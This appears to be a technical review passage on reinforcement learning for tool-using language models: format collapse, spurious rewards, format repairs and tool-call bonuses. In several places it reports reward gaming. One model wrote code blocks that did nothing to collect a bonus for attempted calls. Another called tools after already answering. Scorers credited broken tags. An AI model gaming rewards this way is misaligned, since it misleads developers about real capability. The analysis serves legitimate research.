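ParaVT can't show where the model's habits came from, because its developers did not control Qwen3-VL's pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training small models from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems, each with its own recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and rewarded only correct answers.

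The models quickly settled on one of the formats they had seen in pretraining and largely abandoned the others. In most experiments, they chose the format in which they were most accurate at the start. One model with 150 million parameters first wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but it switched mainly to TinyGSM within one pass through the training problems. A format that is less common at first can therefore become dominant if it earns more reward.

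However, the model didn't always settle on the most accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began reinforcement learning with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM was again more accurate. But the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy fell. So pretraining can affect which habit takes over in ways the initial mix of outputs doesn't reveal.

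Model size also mattered. With all three sets in pretraining, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data switched to ordinary language, even though it had used that format least at the start and was more accurate with TinyGSM. This is another reason to be careful about explaining ParaVT by the strength of a prior. Even when researchers know exactly what a model saw in pretraining, they can't reliably predict from its initial habits which format it will end up using.

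These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify formats from pretraining. They support Yang and colleagues' account of the skip-tool shortcut better than their account of format collapse. Almost every language model learns to answer directly before it is trained to use a new tool. If direct answers earn at least as much reward as tool calls, the model could settle on them, as Zhao and colleagues' models settled on one style of solution.

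Zhao and colleagues' models became more consistent during training, whereas ParaVT's format collapsed, and its model left more tags unclosed. In one experiment, a model that had seen only TinyGSM in pretraining settled on a single style of quotation mark for the notes in its code, although the reward didn't depend on style. If ParaVT's problem were a competition between two tool syntaxes, this result would suggest that one syntax should win and the format should stabilize. That probably didn't happen because ParaVT's model had nearly stopped calling its tool, so neither syntax got much reinforcement, and because its scoring program probably gave credit to answers with broken tags.

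Training details may also have mattered. Most experiments in Zhao and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* used Proximal Policy Optimization. With GRPO, their models also settled on one format, but training was less stable and performance often collapsed briefly before recovering. When they increased the penalty for drifting from the reference copy (from 0.001 to 0.01), a model that otherwise wrote only TinyGSM solutions kept writing some in ordinary language. ParaVT also used 0.01, which may have helped a small share of rival tags survive. But the models in *Echo Chamber* were much smaller than ParaVT's, had no tools and went through no cold start, so the comparison can only suggest explanations.

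#### When the reward carries no information

When calling a tool and skipping it earn the same reward, the reward doesn't help the model choose between them. Completely random rewards are a more extreme version of this situation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, describes the best-known result, which Shao and colleagues reported in 2025. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

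One explanation is that clipping in GRPO strengthens habits the model already has, in this case solving problems by writing code. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the clipping limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore limits how much unlikely tokens can gain but doesn't limit very likely ones, which could make common habits more common even when rewards are random.

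This mechanism would not easily explain why ParaVT stopped calling its tool. Calling was probably the more common choice after the cold start, so a bias towards common habits should have favoured it at first. The bias could help keep tool use near zero once direct answering had become the norm.

Researchers also disagree about whether clipping explains the gains at all. *Checking the Checkers* describes two other explanations. One is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the benchmark in training. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this view and proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The other is that the result depends on the model's strength, because the bias from clipping is too small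 to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

The prompt may have contributed too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that an earlier experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Such changes can substantially shift Qwen-Math's score before training, so part of an apparent gain from random rewards could come from the model learning to present its answers properly. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. These results are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning generally strengthens whatever a model did most in pretraining.

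Informative rewards can also weaken a habit the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote code while solving logic puzzles. Correct rewards made it write code less often, while random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect. Llama almost never wrote code, before or after training. If the same is true of tool calls, a strong initial tendency to call tools would give training a behavior to strengthen or weaken, but would not by itself determine whether the trained model uses them.

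#### A better test of the tool prior

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a design that could test Yang and colleagues' claim more directly. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards, to train copies of one OLMo-2 model saved at successive stages of its pretraining. The earliest copies barely improved with either kind of reward. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and some copies from mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, also reached high accuracy with random rewards. The copies share one architecture, so these differences can't come from comparing two unrelated models, as the differences in ParaVT can.

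A similar experiment on tools would first measure how much probability each copy gives to tool calls in each syntax, then give every copy the same cold start and reinforcement learning. If the tool prior both encourages exploration and breaks the format, copies with a stronger prior should make more calls early in training and also break more of their tags. The experimenters would need to count broken tags separately in rollouts with and without a tool call, since a copy that calls tools more often has more tags to break.

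## Keeping tool calls readable during training

Yang and colleagues tried to keep ParaVT's tool calls readable mainly by rewarding the tags themselves. Hao and colleagues instead interrupted their smaller models' reinforcement learning with rounds of supervised training on correct examples.

### Exploration Anchoring

Yang and colleagues call their format repair Exploration Anchoring. The software writes the opening reasoning tag at the start of every response, so the model can't answer or call a tool before it starts to reason. This is a simple form of constrained decoding, in which software limits the tokens a model may produce. The reward also gives partial credit to a rollout that ends with a tagged answer, even if the rest of its structure is faulty.

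The main addition is a reward for the tags in between. For a rollout y, it is

$$R_{\text{anchor}}(y) = 0.4\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reasoning closed}] + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{full order}] - 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reasoning left open}]$$

Each term in bold is 1 if the rollout meets the condition and 0 otherwise. "Full order" means a reasoning block, then a tool call, then an answer. The released settings multiply the total by 0.5 and add it to the rest of the format reward. Closing the reasoning block therefore adds 0.2 to the reward, leaving it open subtracts 0.15, and completing the full order adds another 0.15.

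The reasoning template and the use of simple rules to score format follow DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Open-R1, an open reproduction of that model, gives equal credit for each reasoning and answer tag. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unclosed reasoning after a standard format reward had failed to keep their rollouts readable.

Forcing the opening tag prevents a model from avoiding the penalty by never starting a reasoning block. Every rollout then either gains 0.2 for closing the block or loses 0.15 for leaving it open.

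Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1, and that two of the correct rollouts and two of the wrong ones close their reasoning. Ignoring the other format terms, the rewards and advantages are:

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, reasoning closed | 1.20 | +1.27 |
| Two correct, reasoning left open | 0.85 | +0.61 |
| Two wrong, reasoning closed | 0.20 | −0.61 |
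| Two wrong, reasoning left open | −0.15 | −1.27 |

The advantages of the rollouts that close their reasoning sum to +1.32, so the update favours closing the block. But it also reinforces the two correct rollouts that left the block open, because accuracy counts for more than format. If all eight answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 for closing the block and −1 for leaving it open. Much smaller format weights would have given the same advantages, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Their size matters only relative to the other parts of the reward.

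Only rollouts that call the tool can earn the full-order term, so it also acts as a small bonus for tool use. This may partly explain why the average rose from 0.02 to 0.19 tool calls per rollout with anchoring but without the paper's other main change, varied frame budgets.

Descriptions of the method differ on which tokens receive the reward. The project page by Yang and colleagues and the ParaVT model card describe a reward that applies only to structural tokens. According to the latest revision of the paper, a program checks the finished text and returns a single number, which contributes to the advantage of every token the main agent wrote. In that case, a rollout with perfect tags and poor reasoning can have its reasoning reinforced too.

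### Closure rates under the repair

Yang and colleagues counted complete blocks in the repaired runs the same way they had for the cold-started model and plain GRPO. Each new sample contained 56 rollouts.

| | Complete reasoning block | Complete and readable tool call | Complete answer block |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cold start | 51.8% | 47.4% | 30.1% |
| Plain GRPO, step 9 | 26.8% | 18.2% | 19.6% |
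| Forced opening without the anchor reward, step 9 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Full method, step 9 | 30.4% | 31.7% | 28.6% |
| Full method, step 19 | 58.9% | 52.6% | 41.1% |

Forcing the opening tag did not help by itself. Only 8 of 56 rollouts had a complete reasoning block, compared with 15 under plain GRPO. This difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the forced tag could also do harm. Some cold-start examples contained only an answer block. A model that would have answered directly now has to start reasoning, and if it never closes the reasoning block, it may never reach the answer.

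The anchor reward seems to have increased the number of complete blocks. At step 9, the full method produced 17 complete reasoning blocks and 16 complete answer blocks, compared with 8 and 6 for the forced opening alone. Both gaps are slightly more than twice their standard errors, but rollouts of the same prompt are not independent. The full method also varied the number of overview frames, which could have contributed to the gaps.

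By step 19, all three rates were higher than after the cold start, but the gains in complete reasoning and answer blocks were only 0.9 and 1.5 times their standard errors. The method probably prevented or reversed most of the damage seen under plain GRPO, but it's less clear that it improved the format compared with before reinforcement learning. More than half of the rollouts still had no complete answer block, although the released model trained for another 35 steps, which may have lowered that share.

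### The peak and the average

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues highlight a rise in format reward from 0.13 to a peak of 0.64. The 0.13 is an average for plain GRPO, while the 0.64 is the highest point of the repaired run, reached after step 45. The repaired run averaged 0.41. Each step used so few prompts that an unusually easy batch could have raised the peak. The project page also claims that the method lifts the format reward above 0.6 and "holds it through the run", but a run that stayed above 0.6 throughout could not average 0.41.

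Even the rise from 0.13 to 0.41 may overstate the improvement, because the experimenters may have scored the earlier runs differently. If the complete blocks in the table receive the default credits for reasoning and answer blocks, the cold-started model scores about 0.25 and the full method about 0.32 at step 19, a much smaller gain.

The paper also gives three conditions for judging whether the method succeeds on other models. Compared with plain GRPO, the format reward should at least double and accuracy should not fall. The tool-call rate should stay at or above half its value before reinforcement learning. ParaVT meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its tool-call rate fell from 2.50 after the cold start to an average of 0.21, about 8 percent of the earlier value.

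### Whether better formatting improves accuracy

An earlier version of the ParaVT paper reported a correlation of 0.86 between format and accuracy across ten checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but the latest revision omits this figure. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.50 to 0.97 even if the checkpoints were independent, and checkpoints from the same run are not, because each one continues training from the one before.

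The correlation also doesn't show that better formatting caused the higher accuracy. Two things that both improve during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A scoring program may also find more answers when the tags are complete, which would raise measured accuracy even if the model understands the videos no better.

In other experiments, the format and accuracy rewards did not move together. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to concise multiple-choice answers and less to verbose ones. The accuracy reward in training rose from 0.15 to 0.24 over 30 steps, while the format reward stayed about the same as in the main run, at 0.39. The new weighting did not improve the final model, whose best checkpoint scored 61.8 percent on VideoMME and 58.3 percent on LongVideoBench, another video benchmark, compared with 62.1 and 60.4 percent for the main recipe.

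They also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on a selection of its own outputs. They sampled rollouts from the cold-started model and added those with a correct format to the supervised training data. Reinforcement learning from this new starting point reached a peak format reward of 0.40, but the extra supervised training had lowered the starting model's score on every benchmark.

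Removing a single term from the reward is a better test of cause and effect. Without the penalty for unclosed reasoning, the average format reward fell from 0.41 to 0.36. If this score included the anchor terms, the real decline was larger, because removing a penalty should raise the score of unchanged outputs. The six multiple-choice scores also fell, by 0.4 to 1.5 points, averaging 0.8. This suggests the penalty helped a little, but each recipe was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

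### Format repairs that failed

Yang and colleagues also tried training on the format reward alone, planning to add the accuracy reward once the format had stabilised. After 160 steps, about three times as many as the released model received, the format reward was still 0.13, with no upward trend.

They suggest that the model needs an accuracy reward to learn the format. But plain GRPO rewarded both accuracy and format, and its format reward also averaged 0.13, so adding an accuracy reward was not enough. An accuracy reward might still be necessary alongside the anchor reward. Training with the anchor reward but no accuracy reward would test this.

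The failure is surprising because the model already wrote well-formed outputs under greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning only had to make those outputs more likely under random sampling, and partial credit should have created reward differences to learn from. The cause might therefore be the reward or the training set-up, such as small batches or slow updates, rather than a general need for an accuracy reward.

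Another experiment removed the gradient from structural tokens, including the opening tags for reasoning and tool calls, so that training updated the model only on the rest of its text. After 11 steps, ParaVT's format reward was 0.11, slightly below the baseline of 0.13, even though this change might seem a natural remedy for the over-amplified control tokens that Hao and colleagues observed.

The earlier version of the paper explained that removing these gradients teaches the model that format doesn't affect reward. The latest revision concludes only that the method did not preserve the format in this run. The more cautious conclusion is better, since a fall of 0.02 could easily be noise. Removing the gradients also stops training from directly repairing tags that are already unreliable, as ParaVT's were after the cold start. It doesn't fully protect the tags either, because updates to other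 tokens change the same network and can still alter a tag's probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the method would work on a model that starts with a reliable format and loses it during reinforcement learning.

### Mixing supervision into reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues tested whether correct examples could prevent the collapse they saw on BFCL-V3, the benchmark of tasks that require several function calls. In one method, they replaced one of the eight rollouts in a group with a correct solution. In another, they gave the model a hint while sampling two of the eight, then removed the hint when calculating the update.

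Other methods alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the experimenters collected every prompt on which all the model's attempts had failed. They then trained the model to reproduce the correct solutions to those prompts, and returned to reinforcement learning. For a set E of failed prompts q with correct solutions τ, the supervised stage minimises

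$$L = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in E}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid q, \tau_{<t})$$

where a_t is the correct action at step t and τ_{<t} is everything before it. The loss falls as the model gives the correct actions a higher probability. These are also prompts from which GRPO learns nothing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rounds of reinforcement learning lasted 50, 100 and 150 steps, so supervision became less frequent as training went on.

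The last method added written reflections. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, wrote each one after reading the smaller model's attempt and the correct sequence of calls. In one example, the smaller model tried to post a message on social media without logging in, then guessed a username and password. In its reflection, GPT-5-mini explained that the smaller model should have asked the user for the login details instead of making any tool call. Hao and colleagues trained the smaller model to produce these reflections as well as the correct solutions.

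The average scores on BFCL-V3, in percent, were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with one correct solution per group | 1.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections and reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

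Only the alternating methods kept both models working through reinforcement learning. A cold start was enough for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-1.7B's score still collapsed to 0 by the end of training, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the mismatched reasoning block described earlier. Before it collapsed, the cold-started Qwen3-1.7B performed substantially better than the same model trained with GRPO alone, so stopping earlier might have saved much of the gain.

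#### Why alternating may work better

Hao and colleagues think that adding correct solutions to a group failed because the model was unlikely to have written them itself. The model moved much further from its reference copy than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Clipping, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't use, could also have limited what the model learned from these solutions, since it restricts unlikely tokens the most.

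The hints may have failed because of a mismatch like the one in Qwen3's reasoning block. The model generated its tokens with a hint in its context, but the update treated them as if it had generated them without one.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may also have mattered. In the main settings, supervised training used a rate ten times that of reinforcement learning. When Hao and colleagues reduced the supervised rate to match, the gains shrank. A correct solution placed in a GRPO group was learned at the lower rate, so comparing that method with alternating training doesn't isolate the effect of alternating.

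For Qwen3-1.7B, the alternating runs also seem to have had 200 steps of reinforcement learning in total (rounds of 50, 50 and 100), compared with 300 in the standard settings. They may have avoided collapse partly because they stopped sooner. Testing the other methods after 200 steps would make the comparison fairer.

#### How much the reflections add

Supervised fine-tuning alone is a more demanding baseline than GRPO alone, because comparing against it shows whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond training on the correct examples. The scores are consistent with a test of 100 tasks in each of four categories. If the test had 400 tasks, the 9-point gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B from alternating with corrections and reflections is about three times its standard error. The model's 3.25-point gain from corrections without reflections is about 1.2 times its standard error.

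The order reversed on Qwen3-1.7B. Corrections alone scored 23.25 percent, while adding reflections lowered the score to 19.5 percent, slightly below supervised fine-tuning alone. The difference between the two alternating methods is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't support expecting reflections to help every model.

It's also unclear why reflections helped Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hao and colleagues believe the model learned the reasoning behind good tool use. But their prompt asked GPT-5-mini to invent three to five similar situations for each failure and write the correct tool calls in exactly the required format, so the small model also got many extra examples of well-formed calls from a much stronger model. Training it on the same calls without the explanations would show how much the explanations contributed.

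#### The cost in another syntax

The alternating methods protected the syntax used in training at the expense of other syntaxes. On ACEBench's unfamiliar tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

| Training | Native syntax | ACEBench syntax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections and reflections | 25.8 | 12.0 |

With reflections, the model still lost more than half of its original score in the ACEBench syntax, whereas supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the score to 0. This loss may not matter much if a developer controls both the model and the parser, because the software can always use the training syntax. It matters more for an open model that other developers will connect to their own tools.

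The scores also fell in the native syntax, so the change in format doesn't fully explain the drop. The training seems to have made the model better at using BFCL-V3's tools but worse at using unfamiliar ones. Its skill at longer tasks didn't transfer well either. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, the model with reflections scored only 4.2 percent in its native syntax, up from 2.5 percent before training.

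## Paying the model to use tools

Even a readable tool call may earn no more reward than a direct answer, so many developers add a tool bonus, an extra reward for calling a tool. Bonuses usually increase the number of calls, but whether they also improve accuracy depends partly on what developers reward: any attempt, each separate call, a correct answer that follows a call, or a call that does the right thing.

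### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose a tool raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent when the call runs, but half of the model's calls are malformed and end in a wrong answer. By the call-or-skip inequality, calling earns 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, while skipping earns 0.6. The bonus b needed to make calling the better choice depends on when the model receives it:

| The model receives b for | Expected reward for calling | Bonus needed |
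|---|---|---|
| A correct answer after a call | 0.4 × (1 + b) | More than 0.5 |
| A call that the parser can read | 0.4 + 0.5b | More than 0.4 |
| Any attempted call | 0.4 + b | More than 0.2 |

A bonus for any attempted tool call can be smaller than other bonuses and still change the model's choice, but it rewards a malformed call as much as a useful one. Hong and colleagues' model exploited a reward of this kind by writing blocks of code that did nothing. If every call were readable, calling would earn 0.8 and the developer would need no bonus.

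ParaVT includes a small bonus for tool calls that parse. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the average number of calls per rollout reportedly fell from 0.21 to 0.04. Much of the little tool use that remained after ParaVT's training may therefore have depended on the bonus. However, the comparison uses only one run of each recipe.

A bonus can also make a model call a tool that doesn't help. If calls always run but lower accuracy from 60 to 56 percent, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers after a call raises the expected reward for calling from 0.56 to 0.616. That exceeds the 0.60 for not calling, so the model learns to call the tool even though doing so makes its answers less accurate.

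GRPO can make this worse on easy prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of eight rollouts call the tool, and a correct answer after a call earns a bonus of 0.1. If three rollouts with a call and three without are correct, the advantages of the four with a call add up to only +0.33. If all eight are correct, the bonus is the only difference in reward, so each rollout with a call gets an advantage of +1 and each without gets −1. The total for the rollouts with a call is then +4. The push towards the tool is therefore about twelve times stronger on the prompt where the model needs it least, and a smaller bonus would not weaken the push on that prompt. A filter that discards groups with identical rewards would keep the all-correct group, because the bonus makes its rewards differ.

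### A fixed bonus for correct answers

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom into images without a cold start. In early attempts, the model was reluctant to zoom and often chose the wrong part of the image when it did. They then used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\; R_{\text{tool}}$$

where the model receives R_tool only if it answers correctly and has zoomed in at least once. Further zooms earn nothing extra.

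Requiring a correct answer removes the bonus for tool calls that end in a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that this discourages unnecessary calls, but an unnecessary call still earns the full bonus when the model would have answered correctly without it.

During training, the model first explored ineffectively, then zoomed often, and finally became more selective. Its score on V*, a benchmark that tests perception of small details in large images, rose from 71.2 to 90.1 percent. The bonus was only one possible cause of this gain, because Zheng and colleagues had also selected questions on which zooming could help, and reinforcement learning improves accuracy even without a bonus.

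*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the ToolsRL method, separates these effects by adding a DeepEyes-style bonus to a reward for accuracy and format. Its bonus is 1, the same as the reward for the answer, so calling a tool gives a higher expected reward whenever accuracy with the tool is more than half of accuracy without it. The bonus raised tool use only modestly. Four of eleven test scores rose and seven fell. The score on rotated and flipped documents rose from 62.6 to 71.1, while one of the two V* scores fell from 89.5 to 80.3.

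The paper also reports that the model trained with the bonus often wrote its answer before calling the tools. A call made after the answer can't improve it, but still earns the bonus if the answer is correct. The evidence is a comparison of example outputs, so it doesn't show how many calls came after the answer.

#### IMAgent without its bonus

A similar bonus had more consistent benefits in a system for questions about several images at once. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *IMAgent*, gave their model one tool for zooming in and another for looking at an earlier image again. The reward was

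$$R = R_{\text{acc}}\,(a + b\,T) + c\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where T is 1 if the rollout used a tool and 0 otherwise. The paper does not give the values of a, b and c.

When Dong and colleagues set the bonus to zero, tool use in Qwen2.5-VL-7B gradually fell to zero. With the bonus, it rose early in training, then declined and levelled off. The effects on accuracy, in percent, were:

| Test | Trained without tools | Tools, no bonus | Tools and bonus |
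|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 81.2 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| HR-Bench 4K (high-resolution images) | 72.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| MIFG-QA (several detailed images) | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| M4Bench (several images) | 48.9 | 47.6 | 55.6 |

The bonus raised scores on all eight tests in the paper, by an average of 2.7 points. The largest gain, 8 points on M4Bench, accounts for more than a third of the combined gain. V* has only 191 questions, so its 3.7-point gain is seven more correct answers. Still, improvement on every test is better evidence for a bonus than the mixed results from ToolsRL. The bonus may have helped because a second look is more useful when the model has several images to keep track of.

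Dong and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL kept using its tool without the bonus. They attribute the difference to the lack of tool-use data in Qwen2.5-VL's pretraining. But in ParaVT, Qwen3-VL-8B did stop calling its tool, so a model's earlier training can't be the only factor in whether it needs a bonus. The two experiments used different tools, and zooming into a detailed image may have improved answers more often than ParaVT's written summaries of short clips.

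### A bonus that fades

A fixed bonus keeps rewarding tool use after the model has learned to use the tool. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su and colleagues instead give a "curiosity" bonus only while the model rarely uses its visual operations on a given question. The model gets the bonus for trying an operation, whether or not its answer is correct. They also cap the number of operations in a response.

A bonus of this kind can take the form

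$$B = \alpha\,\max(H - r,\, 0)$$

for a rollout that uses an operation, where r is the share of rollouts for that question that do so, H is the target share, and α sets the size of the bonus. With a target of 30 percent and α at 0.5, the bonus is about 0.09 if one of eight rollouts uses an operation. It is zero if three do.

Suppose that using an operation lowers accuracy by d while the model is still learning. Tool use then rises as long as the bonus exceeds d, and settles near

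$$r = H - \frac{d}{\alpha}$$

With the same settings, a 5-point loss in accuracy would let tool use settle at about 20 percent, which gives the model some practice. A loss of 15 points or more would still drive tool use to zero. The method also requires the model to try the tool at least occasionally, because if no rollout for a question uses an operation, none earns the bonus.

The bonus stops once tool use passes the target, so any further rise needs another cause, such as better accuracy with the tool. A fading bonus should therefore be less likely to cause overuse, but Kim and colleagues' version pushed tool use to nearly 100 percent with little gain in accuracy. Part of the reason may be dividing by the standard deviation, which can turn even a small bonus into a large advantage on easy questions.

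*Pixelis* (2026) tests whether curiosity is enough when a model has several visual tools. It combines a curiosity bonus with a reward for coherent sequences of tool calls, then removes each in turn. Without the coherence reward, the model hopped between tools and became worse at tracking objects. Rewarding curiosity alone made the model use its tools more often, so counting the calls would not have revealed the problem. Without the curiosity bonus, the model explored less, repeated similar operations and became less accurate. *Pixelis* averages its training measurements over three random seeds, so chance is a less likely explanation than in comparisons of single runs.

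### A bonus for every call

In PyVision-RL, Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to keep using its tool over several turns. The model writes Python code to examine an image or video, and the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,n\;\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

where n is the number of tool calls. A correct answer earns 1.0 without a call, 1.1 after one call and 1.4 after four.

The rewards for tool calls add up. A model that is right 70 percent of the time when it answers directly would earn more reward by always making four calls, even if its accuracy fell to just over 50 percent. So this reward could in principle favour a large loss of accuracy, although that didn't happen.

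Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a cold start on about 7,000 examples with at least two turns of tool use, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 700 steps. With the bonus, the model kept using the tool, and allowing more turns made the number of calls rise faster and further. When they repeated the run with the bonus set to zero, the number of calls fell quickly and stayed low.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model without the bonus was slightly more accurate early in training, but it fell behind after about 500 steps. Similarly, a model trained with up to four turns had no early advantage over one limited to two, but was 1.93 points ahead at step 600. Both results fit the idea that extra tool calls reduce accuracy until the model learns to use them well.

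A short experiment could therefore miss the benefit of a bonus. PyVision-RL trained on 16 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, so 500 steps covered 64,000 rollouts. ParaVT's released model covered about 3,000 rollouts if every step used 56. It's unclear how general the 500-step mark is, since it comes from one comparison with modest accuracy differences.

#### Correct answers that training suppresses

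Rewarding every tool call can discourage correct answers that need no tools. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct. Six of these make three calls each and receive a reward of 1.3, while the seventh makes none and receives 1.0. The wrong rollout receives 0. The mean reward is 1.1, so the correct direct answer has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

This mostly happens on easy prompts. If only six rollouts had been correct, five with three tool calls and one with none, the mean would have been about 0.94 and the direct answer would have had a small positive advantage.

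Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting the groups. For each step, they:

1. sample rollouts for 32 prompts, twice as many as they need;
2. remove groups whose rewards are all the same, along with rollouts in which the code or its output broke the interaction;
3. rank the remaining groups by the standard deviation of their rewards, and train on the top 16.

If four of eight rollouts are correct and each makes three calls, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.65. In the example with seven correct rollouts, it is 0.43. If all eight are correct and only one skips the tool, it is about 0.10. Sorting therefore favours groups that mix right and wrong answers, where a correct answer with few calls is unlikely to fall below the mean. In the experiment, sorting substantially reduced the share of correct rollouts with negative advantages, and removing it lowered accuracy early in training.

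PyVision-RL also doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so in an all-correct group where four rollouts make one tool call and four make none, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05 instead of +1 and −1.

If only one of eight rollouts is correct, and it used three tool calls, the standard deviation is 0.43, the same as when seven are correct. Sorting can therefore make the method discard rare successes on hard prompts, which may be where the tool matters most.

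### Rewarding correct operation

The bonuses described so far don't depend on whether the model used the tool well. ToolsRL trains the model in two separate stages of 200 steps each. The first rewards correct tool operation and output format, and the second rewards only accuracy and format.

For zooming, the first stage compares the model's crop with a box around the object that the question is about:

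$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

TP is the area of the object inside the crop, FP is the irrelevant area inside the crop, and FN is the area of the object that the crop misses. If the object fills 10,000 pixels and a crop of 90,000 pixels contains all of it, the score is 0.71. With equal weights on FP and FN, it would be 0.20. FP has the lower weight because a loose crop is still useful, whereas a crop that misses the object is not. Lowering the weight on FP from 1 to 0.1 raised the average number of tool calls from 2.13 to 3.20 and accuracy on VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, from 42.9 to 46.3 percent.

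For rotating and flipping, the model gets a reward of 1 if the image ends up the right way round and 0 otherwise. For drawing lines and points on charts, it gets partial credit that falls steadily with distance from the correct position. An earlier version rewarded only marks within 10 pixels of the target, and the model rarely discovered how to get that reward. With partial credit, its use of the point-marking tool rose from 0.23 to 0.64 calls per sample.

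The first-stage prompt also requires the model to name which of the resulting images shows the right view. The reward averages two scores, one for the best tool result anywhere in the rollout and one for the image the model names in its answer. When the reward counted only the best result, the model made many redundant calls, since any attempt might be the best. When it counted only the named image, the model explored too little.

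As described earlier, the model's tool use stayed high in the second stage. The ToolsRL paper compares several rewards on eleven test scores, whose simple averages are:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.9 |
| Accuracy | 64.3 |
| Accuracy with a fixed tool bonus | 63.4 |
| Accuracy and correct operation together | 62.3 |
| Correct operation first, then accuracy | 67.8 |

The order of training seems to matter. When the experimenters combined the operation and accuracy rewards in one stage, the model often reverted to reasoning in text alone, and its average score was lower than with the accuracy reward alone. In a separate first stage, the model could not earn its reward by answering directly, so it had to practise using the tools.

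The two-stage model beats accuracy-only training by 3.5 points, but about two thirds of that lead comes from two of the eleven tests. One contains documents rotated and flipped in the same ways as the training data, and the other contains infographics at reduced resolution. The first stage also gave the model 200 extra training steps on mostly the same images. A comparison with 400 steps of accuracy-only training would show how much of the gain came from the tool rewards.

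Like Qian and colleagues' reward, this method needs a reference for each training question, in this case a correct crop, angle or position.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, point out that if a reward adds up separate scores for the tool name, parameter names and values, a call to the wrong tool can earn credit when its parameters happen to match the reference. Their reward gives nothing for the wrong tool and 0.4 for the right one, plus 0.3 if the parameter names match and another 0.3 if the values match too. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.2 percent on API-Bank, a test of function calling, compared with 65.3 percent with Qian and colleagues' reward and 64.8 percent with an all-or-nothing reward.

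However, Liu and colleagues do not penalise extra calls that match nothing in the reference, and they exclude examples that need no tool from reinforcement learning. The reward therefore trains the model more directly in how to make a call than in when to make one.

### Calls triggered by superficial cues

A model can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason, even without a bonus for calling it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not ParaVT's developers) tested whether an irrelevant phrase in the prompt could trigger a call. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math problems, where a Python interpreter helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

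In each training run, one added cue appeared in all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cues were a line naming a web index as the source, a "reference" label, and an instruction to put the answer between tags. None of them affected whether a question needed a search.

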